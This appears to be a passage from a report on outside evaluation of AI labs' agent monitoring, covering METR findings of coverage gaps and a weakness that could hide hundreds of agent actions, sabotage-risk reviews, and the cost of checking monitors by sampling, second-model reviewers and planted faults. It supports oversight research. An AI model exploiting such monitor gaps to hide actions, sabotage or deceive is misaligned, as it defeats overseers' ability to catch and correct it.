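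METR estimated that OpenAI's monitoring system could cover 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent, but only about 75% to 94% of other agent traffic from its strongest models (Cross, *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*, 2026). The testers also found a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. No benchmark could have revealed either problem, because a benchmark tests only the cases that reach the monitor. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the testers have not verified the fixes.

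A similar three-week exercise at Anthropic also found new weaknesses. METR (2026) judged that none of them severely undermined the main claims in the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its model.

Evaluators still depend on the companies' cooperation. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information about how they use and monitor agents. Each company could withdraw without the public finding out, and could redact its own information. METR acknowledges that, partly to protect its working relationships, it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't important to its conclusions.

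Outside evaluators have since gained deeper access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for a METR team, which will publish its results. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring systems. Transluce, one of the four, describes its task in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* as a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

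### Whether models can take over the reviewing

OpenAI had about 1,000 alerts in five months, or six or seven a day, which a small team can handle. But computer security analysts get thousands a day, and 71% of them report burnout, according to Srikumar and Nguyen. They recommend monitoring high-stakes agents more heavily than agents that, for example, summarise meetings. They also mention that network engineers log only a sample of traffic, such as one packet in 1,000. Sampling works well for measuring common events, but at that rate it would miss a single harmful command 999 times out of 1,000.

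Looking for misses takes much more work than reviewing alerts. In the earlier example with a million actions, the monitor let through 5 harmful actions and 989,901 harmless ones. A person checking unflagged actions at random would have to read about 200,000 of them to find one miss. At five minutes each, that is more than eight years of full-time work. Reviewers can save time by starting with the actions that scored just below the threshold, but they will overlook harmful actions that scored far below it.

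A second model can act as the reviewer, but then someone has to check how reliable it is. A third model could review the second, and so on, but adding reviewers helps less than it seems to because models tend to overlook the same things.

A model's criticism can be useful even if nobody trusts the model. If the model reports that a policy lets any producer download any album, a person can check this in a minute. A report that the policy has no faults gives a person nothing specific to check, so its value depends on how often the model finds faults that exist.

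Auditors can estimate how many of a monitor's faults a reviewer has missed by planting extra faults for it to find. If the reviewer finds 80 of 100 planted faults and 8 real ones, it has probably found about 80% of the real ones too, which means there are about 10 in total and 2 are still undiscovered. The estimate is valid only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones. If a model similar to the reviewer invented them, both models may overlook the same kinds of fault, and the estimate will be too optimistic. People therefore need to design at least some of the planted faults or take them from real incidents.

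Models can do most of the searching in this arrangement, while people approve specifications, design planted faults and settle disputed labels. This is far less work than reading every transcript, but people have to repeat it whenever the monitor or the agent changes substantially. If they had to confirm the labels of 3,000 fresh cases for each new version, at five minutes per case, it would take 250 hours. A company that releases a new version every month and needs 3,000 cases for each of 15 categories of harm, to get a separate result for each, would need more than 20 people working on labels full time.
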